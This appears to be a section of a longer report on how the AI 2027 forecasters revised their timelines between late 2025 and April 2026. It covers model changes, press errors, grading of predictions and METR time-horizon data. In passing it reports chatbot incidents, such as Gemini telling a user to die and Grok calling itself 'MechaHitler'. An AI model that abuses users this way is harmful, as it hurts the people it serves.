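Kokotajlo's intuition was that AC was less than five years away and that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. He trusted such intuitions because he had based his 2021 forecast almost entirely on them. Yet he wrote that "probably it is my intuitions that are wrong" and mostly deferred to the model. In the version of the announcement on the team's blog, he kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, to a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. In another version, he added a year,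 which would put his median for AC in 2030. But the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update gives his previous median as late 2029.

He also checked the result by extrapolating revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was roughly $20 billion and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He was right to trust this extrapolation less than the model, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

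Kokotajlo was inclined not to treat the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons as a reason for earlier dates. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and he saw no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. He thought a better explanation was that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning since 2024, which they could not keep doing at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute. He considered a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, but events in 2026 ran counter to that expectation.

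He wrote in his notes that he had private information favouring somewhat earlier dates, and that he planned to revisit the question within one to three months and expected to move earlier when he did. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should normally make part of it straight away. He may have been waiting for information he could discuss openly, or he may have offset the private information with his stated wish to err on the side of caution. Either way, December 2030 was probably a little later than his full evidence supported.

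### A slower expected takeoff

The new model also has a slower median takeoff from SC to superintelligence than the April one. The difference lies mainly in what happens when AI improves its own research taste without any extra computing power. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let *b* be the time each doubling of research speed takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took. The equations above then give:

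b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research, *m* is greater than β, *b* is below 1, and each doubling takes less time than the last. In April *b* was about 0.7. In December the median values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, which makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The authors attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast taste improves, which they now based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures.

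The median changed, but fast takeoffs remained quite likely. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the April model. Unlike the April model, the new one lets computing power grow during takeoff, which keeps progress going when improvements in research taste alone would not be enough. Overall, it gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April model's median.

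Both forecasters expected a faster takeoff than the model projected. Lifland raised the model's probability of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters took five years, whereas Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Kokotajlo also doubted the model's result that takeoff tends to be faster when AC arrives earlier. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if AC arrived late, because a huge stock of chips would have built up by then.

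### Objections in the comments

Most of the serious criticism concerned the role of time horizons. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project blog called superexponential growth "unphysical". The authors had argued that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must reach infinity. The physicist replied that no human works forever. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software has done ten years of it, the physicist argued, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and an exponential trend can reach ten years.

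Kokotajlo replied with a toy model that plots the quality of work against the time spent on it. An AI starts ahead of a person but gains less from each additional hour, and its time horizon is the time at which the person catches up. In an example with invented numbers, the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 2 points an hour. If the AI gains 1 point an hour, the person catches up after 10 hours. At 1.5 points it takes 20 hours, and at 1.8 points it takes 50. At 2 points the person never catches up, so the horizon becomes infinite even though the AI has improved only in ordinary steps.

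The physicist objected that extra time brings smaller and smaller gains for people and AI alike. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were an oversimplification but said that curved ones led to the same conclusion. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume an exponential trend with a lower requirement for AC, and the model's settings allow this.

When Kokotajlo switched his own run to exponential growth and changed nothing else, the AC date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons double about every four months, as they seemed to have been doing recently, it moved back to 2030. He acknowledged that changing the curve also changes what a time horizon means, so the requirement for AC ought to change too. The five-year swing therefore overstates the real disagreement, though nobody had a principled way to estimate by how much.

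A LessWrong commenter argued that replacing a company's programmers takes a certain level of AI capability, regardless of how time horizons grow. If horizons grow superexponentially, AI will reach a 125-year horizon with less effective compute than an exponential trend would suggest. But that results from the scale used to measure capability and doesn't make the programmers any easier to replace. On this view, the date of AC should move earlier only to the extent that a long horizon correlates with the ability to do the job.

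The team replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence of an AC, and that the model has an optional setting for a further gap between the two. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because success on benchmark tasks is good evidence of success at the job only if the tasks resemble the job. METR's trial with experienced developers had just given reasons to doubt that they do. If the commenter was right, the model's dates were somewhat too early.

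Kwa questioned whether horizons of this length mean anything. It's unclear, for example, whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or with less. Another commenter pointed out that METR's longest tasks took people about 16 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 125-year horizon is more than 15,000 times as long. The team said it was assuming a hypothetical extended version of METR's test. This clarifies what the number refers to but isn't evidence that the trend continues that far.

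One objection favoured earlier dates. A reader of the team's blog noted that METR had measured time horizons with a basic scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Better scaffolding can split a long project into parts and catch errors early, so an AI might replace programmers at a much shorter measured horizon. The team replied that METR had since tried other scaffolds, including Claude Code, and had become more confident in its results. The team still considered the concern valid and said that lowering the required horizon a little would be reasonable.

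One commenter disputed the trend itself, arguing that recent gains came from methods that companies could not keep scaling, such as reinforcement learning, expensive human-written training data and models that spend longer on each answer. Lifland replied that his doubling time of 5.5 months was already slower than the recent trend, and that his estimates implied a current research speedup of only 1.1x. The commenter also suggested that AI might match an AC in 2031 but cost too much to use until 2035. Lifland answered that the definition of AC limits its computing budget, so in that case the model's arrival date for AC should be 2035.

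A different complaint concerned research taste. One critic argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on, so it isn't a general ability that grows with effective compute. An AI that had read every textbook would get a one-off boost and then have to wait for new results. The team doubted that a more detailed treatment would change the model's results much. The critic was not persuaded, and suspected that the explosive growth in the simulations came from gains in taste that the team had built in. There were no measurements of AI research taste, so both sides relied mostly on intuition. The dispute matters more for takeoff than for the date of AC, which depends mainly on coding.

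One reader said the move from 2027 to 2031 had reduced their trust in the team, and asked whether anyone could test the new model before AC arrived or 2031 ended. The reader wanted small, dated predictions with a forecaster's name on each. Kokotajlo's notes partly met this request. He had written that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. He also planned to re-estimate his parameters once coding uplift showed a reliable trend. Readers can therefore check whether his later revisions followed these tests, although he didn't say how far any result would move his median.

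METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes an alternative that Kwa developed from his criticisms of the original model. It has eight parameters instead of 33. His main criticism was that changing one parameter, which governs superexponential growth, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. It estimates the fraction *f* of AI research work that AI can do and assumes that people remain the bottleneck on the rest, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2x at 50% automation and 100x at 99%. Kwa estimated that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026.

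Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions, including no superexponential growth and no point at which AI does all of the work. His median date for 99% automation was still 2032, which is some evidence that the December forecast didn't depend entirely on its most disputed parameter. The evidence is weaker than an independent model would provide, because Kwa borrowed much of the structure and the long-run projection of computing power from the original. He also built his version in about 15 hours and called its inputs educated guesses.

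In December, Kokotajlo also wrote that he was nervous about relying so heavily on time horizons, and that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. By August 2026, the forecasters were weighting three ways of setting the requirement for AC, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

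## How the press reported the change in January 2026, and the authors' correction

The December model reached a wider public in January 2026, when several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timelines. Some wrongly reported that he now expected superintelligence in 2034. His median for AGI was December 2030, and the 2034 figure almost certainly came from a simulation that used Lifland's estimates.

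The business magazine Inc made the plainest mistakes. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, around 2030. Sheridan may have taken the month from April 2025, when the team published AI 2027. Sheridan also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the company's goal of building "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", and treated his admission that OpenAI might fail as doubt about superintelligence. The goal Altman described is closer to a SAR, a lower milestone.

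The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* is more careful. It correctly says that the team had thought 2027 the most likely year for automated coding, and that the new model gives no date for AI dominating humanity. But its figures are inconsistent: one sentence gives both "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, about seven years after 2027. The three-year figure probably came from the first version of the December announcement, which used it for the delay to full coding automation. The article also presents Kokotajlo's "around 2030" as his explanation of the December model, although he had posted it in November. It therefore gives readers two dates, 2030 and 2034, without indicating that they came from different forecasters and referred to different milestones.

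Other headlines were about extinction. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The model forecasts what AI will be able to do, so it offered no basis for predicting when humanity would end.

### The errors the authors listed

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted the mistakes by type and named the outlets responsible for each.

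| Error | Outlets named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters | The Guardian, The Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
| Implying that the website's default dates were Kokotajlo's | The Guardian, The Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

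The first complaint is easy to uphold, since the forecasters' own medians at publication were all later than 2027.

The last complaint explains the 2034 figure. When the articles appeared, the model's website still opened with the results for Lifland's median parameters. A note at the top left identified them as his, but a visitor who missed it could easily assume the dates were those of the project's leader. The authors' list omits Inc from this row, although Sheridan attributed 2034 to Kokotajlo by name. It includes The Independent, which credited the figure to the group's new modelling and implied that it was Kokotajlo's only by placing it next to his quotation.

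The 2034 date for superintelligence was earlier than Lifland's own forecast and later than the one Kokotajlo's estimates imply. Lifland's all-things-considered median for TED-AI was January 2035, and superintelligence is a higher bar, so his median for it couldn't be earlier. Kokotajlo put AC in late 2029 and expected the takeoff to last about a year and a half. Medians don't add up exactly, but those two suggest superintelligence in 2031 or 2032. The 2034 date came from a simulation with every parameter set to its middle value, before either forecaster adjusted for what the model left out.

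### How large the delay was

The size of the delay depends heavily on which two dates one compares. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table again uses the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the scenario and in the reported model output | December 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's modal year and his new AGI median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
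| Kokotajlo's old and new AGI medians | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's old and new AGI medians | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Only the last two rows measure how far a forecaster changed his mind. The first row compares one person's most likely scenario with a simulation based on another person's estimates. Kokotajlo's delay could have been between two and three years, depending on when in 2028 his old median fell, but even three years is less than half the gap in the first row.

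Comparing a mode with a median can produce an apparent delay even when nobody has revised a forecast. In the invented distribution used earlier, the mode was 2027 and the median was about November 2030. If the forecaster kept every probability the same but announced the mode one year and the median the next, a newspaper that treated both as "the prediction" would report a delay of more than three years. Kokotajlo's mode and median were only about a year apart at publication, but that year still inflated the apparent delay in the second row.

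Most of the change was not new in January, either. By November 2025, Kokotajlo had already pushed his median forecast back by about two years, and in December he added slightly less than half a year. That last figure may be too high, because he gave his November median only as "around 2030".

The correction also gives a longer history, in which the delay looks modest. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, though these dates are rough conversions from the 30% and then 40% chance he gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040. By November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return", which is not quite the same as AGI, would come by 2030. His AGI median was 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Even with these caveats, he had moved his date decades earlier between 2018 and 2020, and in January 2026 he was back roughly where he had been at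 the end of 2020.

The coverage was also misleading about the reason for the delay. The Independent explained it by citing Kokotajlo's remark that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. Sheridan quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, who said that timelines were stretching as people reckoned with "how jagged AI performance is". Both reasons were relevant to forecasts in general, but the authors had attributed most of the December model's later dates to better modelling. A reader of either article would have concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than forecast, when much of the delay came from the authors correcting faults in their own model. Their correction doesn't list this error, though it matters more than some that it does list.

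### Who was responsible for the confusion

The journalists could have checked their reports against Alexander's launch-day post, the paragraph added to the foreword in November, and a footnote on the scenario's front page about the later medians. Kokotajlo had also told interviewers that his own guess was nearer 2028.

But the authors' presentation had made these mistakes easy to make. They conceded that comparing the old mode with the new model's output was "wrong, but tricky", because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. A reporter who wanted to compare the two modes or the two medians therefore had to search for one of the figures. The project also acknowledged that other people had trouble following the changes, which suggests that careless reporting was only part of the problem.

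Some of the wording in the December announcement added to the confusion. Near the start, the AI Futures Project described a shift of roughly three to five years "in our median for full coding automation". A reporter could reasonably take "our median" to mean what the authors believed, but the figure was the difference between two models' estimates, which the announcement explained only much further down. The forecasters' own median dates for automated coding had moved by about two years at most, or somewhat more after allowing for the switch to an easier milestone.

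The scenario's title did the most lasting damage. One critic had complained that it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. One author, who had preferred another title, replied that the team hadn't been set on this one and would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before the launch. Kokotajlo disliked the idea of renaming the scenario afterwards. He thought this had large downsides as a way to draw attention to something the team had said from the beginning, but he conceded that it might be necessary. He preferred to publish several scenarios with different dates, and said the team was working on one called "AI 2032", built around Lifland's median.

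That preference is defensible, since a scenario has to happen in some year and the authors could hardly rewrite it whenever a median moved. But confusion was predictable, because most people who hear of a forecast remember little beyond its name and won't read a footnote about skewed distributions. The authors chose a name with a year in it and then had to keep explaining that the year wasn't their central estimate. They bear much of the blame for the impression that 2027 was the prediction, though much less for an article that placed the end of the world in April of that year.

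Before posting the correction, the team wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. The team then made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's default and linked to the correction from the December announcement. They also published tables with separate columns for the modal year, the median, and the model's output at median parameters.

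The tables are the more useful fix. With Kokotajlo's parameters as the default, a hurried visitor will at least attribute his estimates to him. But the default still shows a model's output, which visitors could mistake for his own median. A reader of the correction suggested that the team adopt fixed terms for degrees of probability, as intelligence analysts have tried to do. This could have helped correct the impression of confidence, but readers still would not have known whether 2027 was a mode or a median.

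### Sceptics and officials

Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of vindication before the January articles and the new model came out. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, had called the scenario a work of fiction when it was published. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* responded to Kokotajlo's statement of November 2025. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that Kokotajlo agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

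The part about Kokotajlo was roughly right, but it shows less agreement than it seems to. His median of around the middle of 2030 puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 a little below half. Marcus stated flatly that AGI was not coming by January 2029 "and never was", whereas Kokotajlo still considered it a serious possibility. Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to 2030 brought him closer to the sceptics, but his forecast gives little support to Marcus's claim.

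Marcus had also argued that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario described. This is true of any detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls, and the authors would not dispute it. He and the authors disagreed about how likely something broadly similar was to happen within a few years, and the change in Kokotajlo's median was weak evidence on that.

Marcus's complaint about influence is stronger. He wrote that popular podcasts had promoted AI 2027 and refused to let him rebut it, that its talking points had spread to Washington, and that such stories serve as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic by making AGI sound imminent. He asked why so many decisions had relied on speculation. That question would be worth asking even if the scenario proved accurate, because policymakers who treat one vivid story as the forecast will plan badly for other outcomes. But it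 is directed at the audience as much as at the authors. Marcus also went further than his evidence when he wrote that the entire national policy rested on the idea of imminent AGI.

According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan also noticed Kokotajlo's statement and was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, and he had an interest in presenting the change as a scandal. But officials had heard of the scenario. Sheridan wrote that Vice President JD Vance had reportedly read it and later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership on AI. If Krishnan did feel misled, he had some reason to resent the title, but less reason to resent the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. By that November, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, and it had never been 2027 since the scenario's release.

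## Grading the scenario against events in 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 contains predictions about 2025 that readers could check by early 2026. On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the progress they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

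Even a score of 65% implied that AI would take over coding sooner than either forecaster expected, because both had by then moved their medians well past 2027. They treated the grading as another way of forecasting. In this method, a forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events resemble it, and then stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match the speed so far.

### How a prediction becomes a pace

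Each score is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the scenario's speed.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the team published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that figure until October.

pace = time taken in the scenario ÷ time taken in reality = 2 to 3 months ÷ 6 months = 0.33 to 0.5

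The exact score depends on when in June the scenario's company gets there. Lifland later gave it as 44%.

When a predicted level hasn't been reached, calculating the pace of progress requires an assumption about how the scenario gets to that level. The team had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or about 0.2 times the scenario's pace if its scores rise steadily. The best score at the end of the year was still only 81%. Respondents to one survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88% for the end of 2025.

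The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, taken from the runs in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. But the graph that the team originally shared showed a steeper curve because of an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. The lower figure is a fair grade for the graph that people saw. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether the scenario's dates will hold, although it relies on a model that the team had since corrected. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures and thought that their December model would have given one in between.

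The standard for grading 2026 was even looser. Run at the scenario's speed, the April model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours) by the end of 2026. The December model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario, reaches about one working year (roughly 2,000 hours). One reader asked which of the two was the prediction.

The team graded 15 predictions, which had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group the predictions into categories and average those, which gave 58% to 66%. They explained in a footnote that seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had all scored 100%, the other eight would have needed to average 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%.

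They had a good reason to give computing power less weight. Most of their uncertainty about timelines is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capability directly. The choice also made their scenario look less accurate, so it is hard to call it self-serving.

### Stretching the story to fit

In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the same progress takes longer:

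21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

The scenario's takeoff ends with superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 51 months, or mid-2029, so takeoff lengthens from one year to about a year and a half. The table repeats the first calculation with the other averages.

| Average | Pace | Months to full coding automation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
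| By category, lowest | 58% | 36 | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | 25 | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by almost a year, and the starting milestone also affects it. SC arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, not January, and counting from March at the headline pace gives March 2028. January is defensible for an Automated Coder (AC), a somewhat easier milestone, but the scenario doesn't date AC separately. In its own chart, the team allowed for late 2027 to early 2028.

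Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the true dates to be later than simple division suggests. Division works only if progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's speed, but they thought that training compute and the number of human researchers would soon grow more slowly. To account for this, they first set the parameters of the AI Futures Model, without a slowdown, so that takeoff happened on the dates from the division. They then restored the slowdown, and takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, starting about half a year later and ending about a year later than before.

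Even the adjusted start in mid-2028 came before both forecasters' medians for full coding automation. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) cited the 65% figure as one of his reasons for forecasting an earlier date.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warned in the scenario itself that their account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and they thought this stage could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than they depicted. A good score on nine months of data from 2025 is therefore decent evidence for the trends but much weaker evidence for the takeoff. The pace calculation doesn't reflect this difference because it scales the timeline for both by the same factor.

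Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

### What the scenario got right about 2025

Revenue was the clearest success among the numerical predictions. The team predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) would reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. The forecasters in the survey did worse, underestimating the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

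Computing power was harder to grade because companies no longer publish how much they use to train their models. In the scenario, the leading company has a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but their best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, before the scenario begins.

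Most of the qualitative predictions also held up well. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and it struggled to attract many users. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would begin to transform programming out of public view. By September, Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Programmers in the scenario also give these agents instructions through Slack or Teams, which the authors did not think had happened on a large scale.

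Some of these successes deserve little credit. The scenario describes a company that writes rules for its model and trains the model to follow them. Companies were already doing that in April 2025, and the authors admitted this was an easy prediction. They also counted the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the companies had done this partly as a precaution. Anthropic, for example, had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

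AI 2027 did badly at predicting how close the race between AI companies would be. Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now put the real lead at between zero and two months. A reader who questioned whether there was a single leader also pointed out that the public seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. One author agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it. The short delay matters because the scenario's leading company makes much of its progress with models that outsiders can't use.

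The authors did not reach a verdict on the scenario's prediction that late 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors had excluded cases in which users deliberately provoke a model, but Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued more broadly that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned the way they can grade a benchmark score, at least until something goes wrong.

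### Whether the average hides the measure that matters

The scenario's most important number is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the whole takeoff depends on it. This category also had the worst score, at 17%. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, argued that the headline average of 65% concealed this. He read the score as meaning that the speedup had reached only 17% of the level the team had predicted, and said the average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

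Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that he had misread the figure, which measured the pace of progress rather than its level. They wrote AI 2027 before METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. Afterwards they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning. They said the figure was so low because the grade still used the original starting point.

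Invented numbers make this clearer.

| Research uplift | April 2025 | December 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the scenario had it | 1.20x | 1.50x | 0.30 |
| As the team later estimated it | 1.00x | 1.25x | 0.25 |

Uplift rises by 0.05 when measured from the old starting point (17% of the predicted 0.30) and by 0.25 when measured from the revised one (83%).

If AI research were progressing at 17% of the rate the scenario predicted, the 21 months to automated coding would stretch to more than ten years, ending in 2035. But in the invented example, uplift in December matches the scenario's level from about seven months earlier, and the gap is growing only slowly. That would delay automated coding by months rather than eight years.

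This addresses the most alarming interpretation of the 17%, but not the whole objection. The authors suggested that the low grade was arguably too harsh, but overestimating how useful AI already is is still a mistake about the quantity that drives the story. Uplift is also the measure with the thinnest evidence, because the team can't observe it directly and people's own reports vary enormously. In a recent survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x, with individual answers ranging from a 30% speedup to a 700% one, according to one commenter. Even a true coding uplift of 2x would mean a much smaller research uplift, and the scenario has research uplift reaching 1.9x by the end of 2026.

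Kokotajlo also pointed to revenue, which he considered fairly direct evidence of real-world ability. Newman had quoted a pace of 80% for revenue, but Lifland explained that this figure averaged revenue and valuation. Revenue alone had been ahead of the scenario in February and had since pulled further ahead. Valuation had also caught up. The scenario's leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and by that spring OpenAI and Anthropic were both trading slightly above that on secondary markets, where investors resell private shares. One reader cited lower official valuations of about $850 billion for OpenAI and $390 billion for Anthropic.

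Newman accepted the corrections and amended his article, but he interpreted the revenue figures differently. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $60 billion a year, which he considered astonishingly high for such a young technology but very low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested. He took this as a sign that businesses had trouble using AI, or that benchmark scores overstated its abilities.

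Revenue is good evidence that AI was useful outside tests, but it is a poor substitute for measuring uplift, because a company can sell a great deal of AI to other businesses while its own research goes only a little faster. A forecast's inputs can also be accurate on average while one bad input makes the forecast wrong. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an earlier AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. According to a review by Scott Alexander that the commenter quoted, this error was enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

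Newman was therefore right to want uplift reported separately from the average. Uplift also changed more than any other measure later in the year. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from a METR estimate that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

### The higher grades of July and August

In July, the authors added a note to the February article saying that new data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, gave the full revision: roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Dividing as before gives a date for automated coding between March and October 2027. The team used 75% as its central figure, which gives August 2027. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast only one month earlier in response.

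Part of the rise reflects real events, above all the growth in revenue and valuations. But the team also changed what it was grading:

- It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, because they were old.
- It did not grade the computing budget of the largest Chinese company, because it had too little data.
- It gave separate estimates for the uplift from public models and from models that companies use internally, where it had previously used one number for both.

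Removing old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current speed. But leaving out the mid-2025 benchmarks probably raised the score, because they included SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst results in February. Dropping the compute predictions may have lowered it, since most of those had been on schedule. The authors called these changes minor, and they may be, but the February and August figures aren't directly comparable. Grading the August data by the February rules as well would have been useful.

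The team included in the list what they called their biggest predictive error. They had predicted that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well have been right about that, but choosing a measure in advance is supposed to guard against relying on such impressions.

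Their verdict on the story itself was mixed. They considered the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It describes an AI that solves well-defined coding problems extremely quickly but, like a scatterbrained employee, works best under careful management. The chapter's main number, a 50% speedup in algorithmic progress, was less accurate. In August, the pace for uplift was still far below the others.

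The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government nationalises AI research and begins merging the best researchers into one collective, which ends up with almost half of the country's AI computing power. China also builds a huge new data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. The authors said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if any of this had happened. Two details held up better. The scenario puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and the real gap was about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors also still thought it reasonable that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power, though they did not know the figure well.

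Security at the AI companies also lagged behind the scenario. By mid-2026 the scenario's leading company can protect itself against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls SL3. The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached SL3, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. They acknowledged that the companies might rate higher if judged only on how well they protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

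The pace figure includes none of this. China and security have little direct effect on when AI will automate coding, and more on what happens around that time. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the leading company's model and the fear of falling behind keeps both countries racing, so the scenario could be wrong about the politics even if its dates are nearly right.

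## Faster coding agents bring the dates forward in April 2026

On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts substantially earlier for the first time since publishing AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, which gives the approximate dates in the last row.

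| Median | Kokotajlo, January | Kokotajlo, April | Lifland, January | Lifland, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

The revision reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's AGI median since April 2025, and a little less than half of the delay in Lifland's. The main reason was that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than either had expected. December's revision had mostly corrected their modelling, but this time they kept the model and changed its inputs, above all how fast time horizons double and how long a time horizon an AC needs.

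### METR's new set of tasks

The authors switched to the new version of METR's test that *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced on 29 January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, because the best models could already do most of the old tasks. It also moved the test to different software, which made little difference to the scores.

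Time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. Since 2024 they had doubled every 89 days, compared with 109. Some of this apparent acceleration came from remeasuring old models. The table shows the 50% time horizons of the two models whose scores changed most.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
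| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth over 21 months | 16-fold | 59-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

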